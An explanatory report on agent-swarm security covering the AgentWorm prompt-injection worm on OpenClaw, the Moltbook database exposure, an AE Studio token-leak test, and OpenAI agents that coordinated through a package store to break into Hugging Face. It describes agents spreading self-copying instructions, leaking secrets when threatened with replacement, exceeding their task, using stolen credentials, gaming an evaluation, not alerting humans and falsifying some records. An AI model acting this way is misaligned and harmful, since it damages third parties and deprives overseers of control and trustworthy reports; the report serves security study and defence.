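OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging apps. By April 2026 it had more than 40,000 active installations. Its agents have separate operators and meet in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for agents, so no central planner directs them. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an OpenClaw worm, which is a set of malicious instructions that copy themselves from one machine to the next. They tested it on unmodified OpenClaw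 in a private network.

OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions whenever a session starts. An infected agent asks another agent to add "setup steps" to this file. If that agent agrees, the attacker's command runs at every restart, and the agent sends the same request to other agents it meets. The request can arrive as a link to a web page, as an add-on (called a skill) from a public marketplace, or as text in the chat.

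Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models from early 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, ran the command after a restart and passed the worm on. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The infected agent could try up to three times, which raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, from 54% on the first attempt to 78%.

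Skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for chat text and 51% for web links. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the technology company Cisco in which 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. This suggests that public skills get little checking, although a vulnerability is not itself a worm.

The worm's instructions were still in the file after five restarts in all 90 further trials. Zhang and colleagues also followed the worm for up to five steps from agent to agent. It travelled 4.8 steps on average through skills but 3.0 through chat text, because each agent reworded the text slightly and the request became vaguer. An adapted version worked in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, which was developed separately and scans skills before installing them.

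Nobody released the worm, so Zhang and colleagues calculated its effect on 40,000 installations. They assumed that each agent meets five others per cycle. Their formula predicts that 95 to 97% of agents remain infected if operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37 to 58% if they clean up half. At the average success rate, the same formula implies that operators would have to clean up about 76% per cycle for the worm to die out.

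These projections are probably too pessimistic. The 63% success rate allows for three attempts of up to eight turns each, which is a lot to fit into every meeting. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread in real chats, where other messages compete for attention and people may notice an odd request.

### Why a valid signature doesn't stop the spread

In all these attacks, genuine members send the infected messages, so each message can carry a valid signature, as agent 4's false report did. If agent 4 copies hidden text from a contract into its entry, agent 7 can become infected by reading that entry. Agent 7's next entry will also carry a valid signature, so the infection spreads through the group even though every identity check succeeds.

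According to *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), the weak point is that one agent's output becomes another agent's trusted input. Agent 7 can identify agent 4 as the source of the entry, but not the supplier's contract from which agent 4 took part of it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about messages that agents summarise or translate on the way. Each exchange may be valid, but a later agent can't judge the content properly if its origin has been lost.

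OpenClaw's users seem to have focused on authentication, the less useful kind of protection. Of 36 backed-up configurations that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub, 29 required authentication to reach the agent, but none limited what the agent could do afterwards. The worm arrives in a session that has already been authenticated, so authentication does not stop it.

Signatures can still show an investigator who infected whom, and so which agents to isolate, but by then the infection is already inside.

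### Defences and what they cost

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that prompt infection was among the attacks that existing defences covered least, and that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

One of the few defences designed for the problem is to label each agent's reply so that the next agent can tell it came from an agent and not from the user. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling did little alone. It stopped every attack they tested when combined with marking, an older technique that makes untrusted text look different from instructions, and all but 3% when combined with a written warning to the model.

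An attacker who knows about the labels might do better. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* cites attacks that adapt to filters and get past them at least 85% of the time. Labels are also hard to use in a swarm, because nearly everything its members read comes from other agents. If agent 7 ignores all requests from agents, it will also ignore a legitimate note that contract 57 still needs reading.

Zhang and colleagues tested written rules on four of their models. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success from 65% to 55%, and a specific ban on changing the instruction file at a stranger's request reduced it to 37%. They then tried OpenClaw's own technical controls, with these results for each stage of the infection:

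| Control | Instructions saved | Command ran | Worm passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands may run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting commands makes the attacker's command fail, but the agent keeps the instructions and continues to infect others. A sandbox is a sealed-off area in which the agent works, and OpenClaw discards any changes made there when the session ends, so the worm can't stay in the instruction file. An agent in a sandbox presumably can't keep useful changes to its own files either, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure that drawback. A sandbox also might not stop text that spreads within a single conversation, as in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, because such text can spread without being saved.

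None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations on GitHub had the sandbox switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical. Inconvenience is probably one reason they leave it off. One user complained that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and switched to a weaker setting.

Making agents forget sooner also slows an infection. When Gu and colleagues cut the album from ten pictures to two, the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. The share still reached 90% by about round 23, and the agents lost most of their visual memory.

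Quarantine works on the same principle, since isolating or cleaning a carrier raises $\gamma$. With $\beta = 0.8$, the infection dies out if the system isolates or cleans at least 40% of carriers in every round. It has to find them first, and a monitor that looks for harmful behaviour will miss carriers without symptoms. Gu and colleagues saw such carriers in some failed attacks, where the picture kept spreading although the agents had stopped producing the exact harmful sentence.

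A stricter monitor would catch more carriers but also isolate more healthy agents. In a swarm of 1,200, a false-alarm rate of 1% would isolate about 12 healthy agents per round. If the agents have separate operators, each operator has to clean its own agents, and a cleaned agent can be reinfected by an old entry on the shared list.

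## Moltbook, an open social network for agents

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents write posts and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people may only read. Matt Schlicht, who runs the software company Octane AI, launched it on 28 January 2026. Most members run on OpenClaw, the software that AgentWorm infected on a private network.

Moltbook is a swarm built around a shared board, where every member can read the public posts and nobody assigns work. It is a loose swarm because the members have no common task. The site can lock an agent out, but only its owner can switch it off. Many members also work elsewhere, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes personal assistants and coding agents that visit the forum on the side. An agent that reads a stranger's post may therefore also have access to its owner's email or code.

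### How an agent joined

An agent registered through Moltbook's API, the interface that lets programs use the site, and identified itself from then on with an API key. The key was a bearer token, so any program that sent it could post, comment and vote as that agent.

An owner could claim an agent by posting a message on the social network X, but agents did not have to be linked to a human. A claim shows only that the holder of an X account says the agent is theirs, and does not establish who writes the agent's posts.

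The ban on human authors applied only to the website. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains that Moltbook's interface limited human participation, while agents posted through the API. The website had no box for human visitors to type in, but the API accepted any text sent with a valid key. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in by copying the commands that agents use.

According to Schlicht, agents check Moltbook about every 30 minutes. Any post they read can carry a prompt injection. The agents also follow a checklist, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that they ignored soft guidance such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in that checklist. This suggests that whoever can edit the checklist has far more control over the agents than someone who only posts advice.

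### A database that anyone could edit

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook's whole database was open to the public. The site stored its data with the hosting service Supabase, and the code of its web pages contained a database key that any visitor could read. Such a key is often harmless. TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster* quotes Wiz as explaining that the key merely identifies the project if the owner has switched on row-level security, a set of rules about which entries each visitor may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that anyone with the key could read and change all the data without logging in.

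The database held the API keys of 1.5 million agents, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the messages contained complete credentials for other services, including OpenAI's. CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook* gives a smaller count, the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners. The larger count probably includes people who had only signed up for early access to a future product, since a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss says their addresses leaked too.

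Fortune reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, could have posed as any agent on the site. An outsider could also have rewritten existing posts, which would still have appeared under their authors' names. An attacker could easily have spread a prompt injection this way, by inserting it into a popular post by a well-known agent and waiting for other agents to fetch it.

Digital signatures would have helped, because the database would have held only public keys and a rewritten post would have failed signature verification. An attacker with write access could still have replaced an agent's public key, so readers would have needed to get the genuine key from somewhere other than Moltbook.

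The site deployed a first fix within a couple of hours of Wiz's warning, according to ThreatCluster, and later fixes blocked outsiders from changing data. 404 Media also reported that anyone could take control of the agents. Moltbook went offline for a time and reset every agent's key. One advantage of a central authority is that it can cancel 1.5 million keys at once. But Moltbook could not cancel the OpenAI credentials in the private messages, so their owners had to do that themselves, if they knew that their agents had sent them.

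SiliconANGLE (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the data before the fix. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder would have used the same database key as ordinary visitors' browsers and may have left few distinctive traces.

Schlicht has said that he wrote none of Moltbook's code and left the programming to AI (Krebs on Security, 2026). Wiz's researchers often see exposed keys in software made this way, according to Red Sky Alliance's *What is Moltbook & Why Did it Attract Our Attention?*. The flaw was an ordinary website mistake, unrelated to how agents behave, but its consequences were larger than usual because the accounts belonged to programs that act on what they read.

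### Eighty-eight agents per owner

Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. According to The Daily Wire, Nagli was able to register about 500,000 of them because nothing limited how fast one person could create accounts. Excluding his accounts, the average is about 59.

Neither average describes a typical owner, since a few people with automated scripts could account for most of the total. The averages also don't show how many of the accounts were AI agents, because Moltbook had no way of checking whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person with a script. Nagli concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

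Far fewer accounts ever wrote anything. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted the authors of posts and comments over nine days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues collected profiles over 40 days. Their counts look small beside the site's own:

| What someone counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered accounts, early February 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Human owners in the exposed database | 17,000 |
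| Agents that wrote something in nine days (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) | 27,269 |
| Agent profiles collected over 40 days (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | over 120,000 |
| Registered accounts, June 2026 | 2.9 million |
| Accounts that Moltbook called "human-verified", June 2026 | 206,839 |

If the nine-day collection was complete, fewer than 2% of the 1.5 million accounts took part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless accepts the headline number, describing Moltbook as a society of over two million agents with no human users in the loop. Wiz's findings undermine both the agent count and the claim that no humans are involved. The number of registrations mostly measures how often people ran the registration command, and a forum that ranks posts by votes from such accounts is open to a Sybil attack.

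### What they posted

Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that the agents produced forms of government, economies and religions within three to five days. Social engineering, or manipulating the reader by persuasion or deceit, made up 31.9% of the attacks they found in posts, and prompt injection made up 3.7%. Posts containing attacks attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages measure how common each kind of attack was, not how often it succeeded. Engagement is a poor measure of success because a malicious post also gains engagement when agents reply with warnings or the attacker comments from spare accounts. Some of the attackers may have been people.

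*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik that found language urging the reader to do something in 18.4% of posts. Such posts could spread an attack, but the count presumably also includes harmless suggestions such as "try this library". The paper also cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. An attacker who got one post to the top, by skill or with fake votes, might therefore reach much of the active membership.

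The agents may also have had little influence on each other. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, and they judged 88.8% of comments to be shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. An agent that comments without engaging with a post may be hard to persuade, but it can still follow an instruction in the text, because prompt injection doesn't require a conversation.

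### A puzzle to keep people out

In February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to screen out humans rather than bots. Before posting, the author has to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle written in garbled text, within a time limit that is easier for a language model to meet than for a person. Critics soon noted that a person can write a script that passes the puzzle to an AI and then posts whatever the person likes.

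Even a perfect puzzle would only show that an AI took part. It wouldn't identify the agent or its owner, or show whether the agent chose its own words. An investigator may need all of these facts to tell a hostile owner from a stolen key or an infected agent.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and brought the team into its AI division. The site is still running. By June, about 7% of its registered accounts counted as human-verified. This figure is more useful than the total number of accounts, but it doesn't show how many different people verified them.

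### Twenty-four strangers who wanted a token

Better identity checks would have prevented much of the trouble at Moltbook, but they would not protect an agent that gives its credentials away. In autumn 2026, AE Studio, a company that builds software and does AI safety research, tested how readily agents do this. It asked coding agents running on nine models to repair a broken pricing service. It also gave each agent a private token and explicitly told it to keep the token secret.

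The agents had access to a forum with 24 other agents. It contained the solution, but its members demanded that a newcomer first post the token and run an installation script. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, the agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. On the control, an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

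The demand was social engineering, with no hidden text and no exploitation of a software flaw. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found social engineering far more often than prompt injection on Moltbook. AE Studio's test measured how often such a demand succeeds, which counts of posts can't show. The demand may have looked normal to the agents, because legitimate services, including Moltbook, routinely ask new members to present a key and follow setup steps. An agent has to work out that this particular token is for something else.

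The two rates understate the danger to the token. A script that runs on the agent's computer may be able to read the token there, so an agent that refuses to post the token could still lose it by running the script. Agents posted the token, ran the script, or did both in between 24% and 39% of trials, depending on how often the two overlapped.

Some agents were also told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of the agents threatened this way, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those that weren't threatened.

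### How far to trust the result

The study was an internal hackathon. The nonprofit AI Alignment Foundation sponsored it, according to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. It used one task and one kind of bribe, and the figures come from press accounts that are not entirely consistent. Fifteen per cent of 181 trials is about 27, and 24% is about 43, yet TechRadar also reports 43 agents that gave up the token and 117 runs of the script. The larger counts may come from a wider set of trials, or someone may have mixed up the categories.

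The control is a more serious problem. TechRadar doesn't report whether anyone on the ordinary forum also asked for the token. If nobody did, the comparison of 15% with 2% is mostly between agents that were asked for the token and agents that weren't. It would show that asking works, but not that a crowd of 24 works better than a single stranger. Measuring "swarm pressure" would require a control in which one agent makes the same demand with the same reward.

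The averages also combine very different results from different models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. If those trials were among the 181, the other eight models together posted the token in about 21% of their trials and ran the script in about 33%. Most of the leaks came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

TechRadar stresses that the cheaper models leaked more. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs only $0.30 per million input tokens, but GLM-5.3 costs $1.40, which is closer to GPT-6.1-Sol's $2. Leaking may depend less on price than on how each developer trained its model to treat secrets and strangers.

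That training is changing. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports, citing the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging those agents, and encourages them to pursue goals together. The article raises the question of whether agents with these habits could be tricked by outsiders on the open internet. GPT-6.1-Sol's record is some evidence that they would not be, at least by requests as blatant as AE Studio's, though a stranger who first spent an hour being helpful might have more success.

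### Keeping the secret away from the agent

The agents were explicitly told to keep the token secret, but in some trials they leaked it anyway. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, advises people to assume that outsiders can get anything the model can access, and to think about where they store their secrets.

One way to follow his advice is to give the token to a small separate program. When the agent needs the pricing service, it sends its request to this program, which adds the token and forwards the request. The agent never sees the token, so it can't paste it into a forum. The program would still forward a harmful request that a stranger had persuaded the agent to make, so it also needs authorisation rules, such as a list of the requests it will accept. Protecting against the installation script requires a different measure, such as the sandbox that stopped the OpenClaw worm.

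An owner can cancel a leaked token, but only after learning of the leak. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. With the script, agents disclosed 15 of the 117 runs unprompted and 109 when asked. An owner who ended every job by asking the agent what it had shared and what it had run would have caught nearly all of these cases.

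## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They used a forum that OpenAI's agents had made themselves, whereas AE Studio's researchers built the forum on which their agents gave away a token. OpenAI was running a test in which each agent was supposed to work alone.

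*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest study of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's reasoning and actions, along with a copy of the forum. OpenAI and Hugging Face have also published accounts, which don't always agree with this study or with each other.

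### A package store turns into a shared board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", data that it can normally get only by breaking into the program. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July it started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 95% of those that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

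The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran for them. The store did not isolate its users from one another, so an agent that was allowed to install software could also see traces of other agents' activity and leave entries for them to read.

Agents had used the store this way before. OpenAI traces the first message board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file and left a note asking others to upload it. Many jobs then used the same credential for the store, so the credential could not identify which job was using it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI replaced it with an empty one, stopped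 giving new jobs the shared credential, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were leaving notes again by the afternoon of 8 July.

Emptying the store had not changed the model, which had been partly trained while the earlier board existed. In one of the model's training runs, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The company also trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes this habit carried over to situations where agents had no such tool.

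Agents used the board mostly when they were stuck. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Their figure is higher than 22%, possibly because models have solved some of the impossible tasks in other ways.

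### From the first note to the break-in

The dates below combine the accounts of Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents leave their first notes by about 16:00. Another agent starts what becomes the main board at about 23:00. |
| 9 July | One agent begins to hand out work to many others. |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and posts them on the board. |
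| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data. Hundreds join the attack over the following hours. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons that remain unknown. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
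| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible. |

The main board began with one request for help on an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers, or processing units, that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

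### Why nearly all of them joined

Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. Over 90% joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many transcripts show that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

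The agents had little to gain from the attack. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks. The false belief spread from agent to agent, much as false statements did in the groups Yu and colleagues tested, though here no agent was lying. No agent had seen the scorer, so none could correct the others.

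The three accounts describe the motive differently. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, calls it an attempt to cheat the evaluation, which covers both. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most evidently gave both reasons, and the accounts disagree less than they appear to. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers had little time to check the results.

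Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping other agents, but the transcripts contain many cases of it. Some agents ran experiments because the results might be useful to the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own task. They may have done this because OpenAI trained them to collaborate, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

### Coordinators that nobody appointed

The agent that started the main board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It chose a similar name, part of which OpenAI has redacted, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes on the work so far. The new agent complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign jobs.

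It sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from near 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to other agents. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

Its authority depended entirely on the other agents' cooperation. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the reluctant agent's reasoning suggests it gave in. The kind of orchestrator that Gao and colleagues describe doesn't have to persuade its subagents, because it creates them and chooses their tools.

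This was still mostly a swarm, judging by the three questions for telling a swarm from an orchestrated system. Coordinators assigned some of the work, but only 25 of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Any agent could read the whole board, although its main list grew so long that some agents set up separate mailboxes. No coordinator could switch off another agent. But an agent that got its job from the successor was, for that job, in much the same position as a worker in an orchestrated system.

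A system can therefore change from one kind to the other while it runs. A company that launches a thousand separate agents without an orchestrator may have several unplanned ones two days later. A defence that relies on watching the orchestrator would first have to find out which agents have taken on that role.

Stopping the coordinators might not be enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis for Wijk and colleagues, picked out eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then dropped sharply. But so many other agents stopped at the same time that the drop is weak evidence of how much the coordinators mattered. By the next day, an agent named CDA23 was coordinating much of the remaining work.

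### Permission from the board

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to block a plan, and some shared files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. When one owner went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then replaced a missing file itself, and the owner later thanked it.

These rules sometimes restrained the agents. One had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher who controlled a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

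More often, the rules made forbidden actions look permitted. One agent found credentials for a cloud service, saw no hold on them on the board, and concluded that it could try them to see what they gave access to. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. With no orchestrator to decide what each agent could do, the agents relied on the board and treated silence there as consent. That silence could not authorize their actions, because neither the cloud service's customer nor OpenAI had granted any permission.

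### Names that any agent could use

Every agent on the board chose its own name, and nothing stopped another agent from posting under it. Wijk and colleagues at first doubted that a name referred to the same agent each time. Once they could match messages to transcripts, they found that it usually did. Mix-ups still happened, partly because agents often named themselves after their tasks. Three agents with the same task used the names 23619B, 23619E and 23619F.

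An agent impersonated another by accident. On the morning of 13 July, it admitted that it had confused two names, posted as the other agent and set off an action by mistake. A second agent raised the possibility of deliberate impersonation in its reasoning, noting that "names can be posted by anyone". Wijk and colleagues describe only the accident in detail and report no confirmed case of deliberate impersonation.

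The agents responded by introducing digital signatures. CDA23 posted a public key under its name and announced that future go-ahead orders would need a signature. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. A later group of agents found the board after 13 July and signed many more messages.

The scheme had no certificates, so whoever first posted a key under a name became the owner of that name, an approach known as trust on first use. It would have let the other agents detect a stranger who later posed as CDA23, but not one who had claimed the name first. The scheme also depended on agents checking the signatures. Some did, but one saw that a message appeared to be signed and acted on it without checking.

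CDA23 was helping to direct an attack on OpenAI's package store at the time. The signatures made its orders harder to forge, which helped the attackers avoid confusion among themselves. A defender could have disrupted the group with false orders more easily on 12 July than on 14 July.

### One agent's find, available to all

The agents got into Hugging Face with bearer tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed. A single agent found the tokens, confirmed that they worked and posted them to the board, after which any agent that read the board could use them. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, all in a public dataset, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two, which may be only the first ones the agent tested.

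The same thing happened with credentials that agents took from Hugging Face's own servers the next day. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol picked up such a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset without repeating the break-in. Agents that share a board can all use the access that any one of them finds and posts, so limiting what each agent may do protects little if one of them finds a powerful token.

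According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, once the attackers could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. It recommends the long-standing remedies of giving each credential as few rights as possible, making it expire soon, and monitoring the accounts that programs use.

Short-lived tokens would probably have helped at the start. The first leak from Hugging Face's servers came about 19 hours after the tokens were posted, so tokens that lasted one hour would have expired by then. They would have helped less later, because the agents obtained keys that Hugging Face's systems use to issue tokens, and anyone with such a key can make a new token whenever the old one expires.

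### Seven hundred agents that looked like one

The transcripts show about 700 agents, but Hugging Face could see only what the intruder did, not how many agents were involved. Its first announcement described an "autonomous agent framework" that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and said it did not know which AI model was behind it. Its later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to "an autonomous AI agent".

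Hugging Face had reconstructed the actions from logs on a code sandbox. The sandbox was probably the rented machine through which many of the agents sent their requests, since they used such a machine as a base for the attack. Hundreds of agents that share a machine and stolen credentials leave much the same traces as a single busy agent, because outsiders can identify only the account from a credential and only the machine from a network address.

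OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating an alert on its own systems, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face, which was investigating the same attack, to cancel the credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

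The transcripts allowed much more precise tracing of messages. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote each one. They matched six more to a likely agent and could not match the last. This required a nearly complete set of transcripts, which OpenAI supplied only on their third visit. OpenAI had chosen the earlier set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and by its own estimate they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator who starts from the most obvious traces can therefore miss most of the participants.

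Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale examples in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. A log that an agent can write to is weaker evidence than one it can't reach. The same problem arises with signed records of agents' actions.

### What the investigators could not check

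Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. The model made errors that the researchers noticed only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The figures of 700 attackers and 10% of assignments both come from this kind of automated sorting and are best read as estimates.

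The copy of the board has gaps too, since agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after some agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them change the board. OpenAI also set the dates of the inquiry and removed some details as trade secrets. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document is a check on the other.

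Nobody has tested how much of the harm came from the agents working as a group. A fair test would repeat ExploitGym with the same model, tasks and internet access but without a board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have achieved alone. The clearest examples are experiments that ended the run of the agent doing them, because only other agents could use the results.

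There is also evidence that one agent could have started the break-in alone. In May, an agent in a training run had already used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. In July, a single agent found both the tokens and the first way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. The board probably helped mainly by making the break-in faster and broader. Once the agents could run commands on one worker, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

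### Cutting off access

Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, closed the flaw and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents that were still running detected that their access had failed, but did not always identify the cause. One attributed the error to an overloaded service and decided to wait. Another reported on the board that its token no longer worked, so the others did not need to try it.

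On 20 July, OpenAI staff disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. Within three days they had shut down the known jobs that used the internal model or closely related models, though they found one more on 29 July. OpenAI could do all this because it owned the machines, the store and the model.

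OpenAI reports that the agents also stored files in a user's account at another company, which it does not name, and ran code in a testing application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open. On 19 July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Most of this break-in was not visible to Wijk and colleagues, whose inquiry covered events only up to 13 July.

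Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model. These agents found a signing key and a program for making tokens in a part of the package store that anyone could read, where agents from the earlier attack had left them. They used both to make themselves administrators again. Hugging Face had locked out the last of the original attackers six days earlier, but the key those attackers had stolen from OpenAI still worked.

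## Attacks by a trusted member when tasks pass from agent to agent

Investigators could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had logs of nearly all the agents involved. If every agent had belonged to a different operator, nobody would have had all the logs. Laws and colleagues studied this situation in hop-by-hop systems, where each agent does part of a task and chooses which agent gets the rest. They measured how much harm one dishonest member can do, then designed a signed record that travels with the task and shows which agent did what.

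In *AgentNet*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) attacked a system they had designed. Each agent in AgentNet has a router, which decides whether to do a task, split it or forward it, and an executor, which does the work. The agent also keeps a memory of successful tasks and looks up similar ones when a new task arrives.

### One task and three agents

The test tasks came from HiddenBench, a set of 65 group puzzles introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025). In each puzzle, the facts that all members share favour a wrong answer, and the right answer becomes clear only when the members also pool the private information that each of them has.

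In one puzzle, people have to evacuate to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by road. The shared facts make North Hill look worst, since a mudslide has blocked its walking trails and its only shelter is a school with little privacy. The original puzzle has four agents with one private fact each. In a version for three agents, A knows that the river is just below the bridge, and B knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. C knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked it. The messages might then look like this:

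| Message | Work done so far | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| User to A | None | Choose where to go |
| A to B | The river is just below the bridge | Find out whether it will rise, and check the tunnel |
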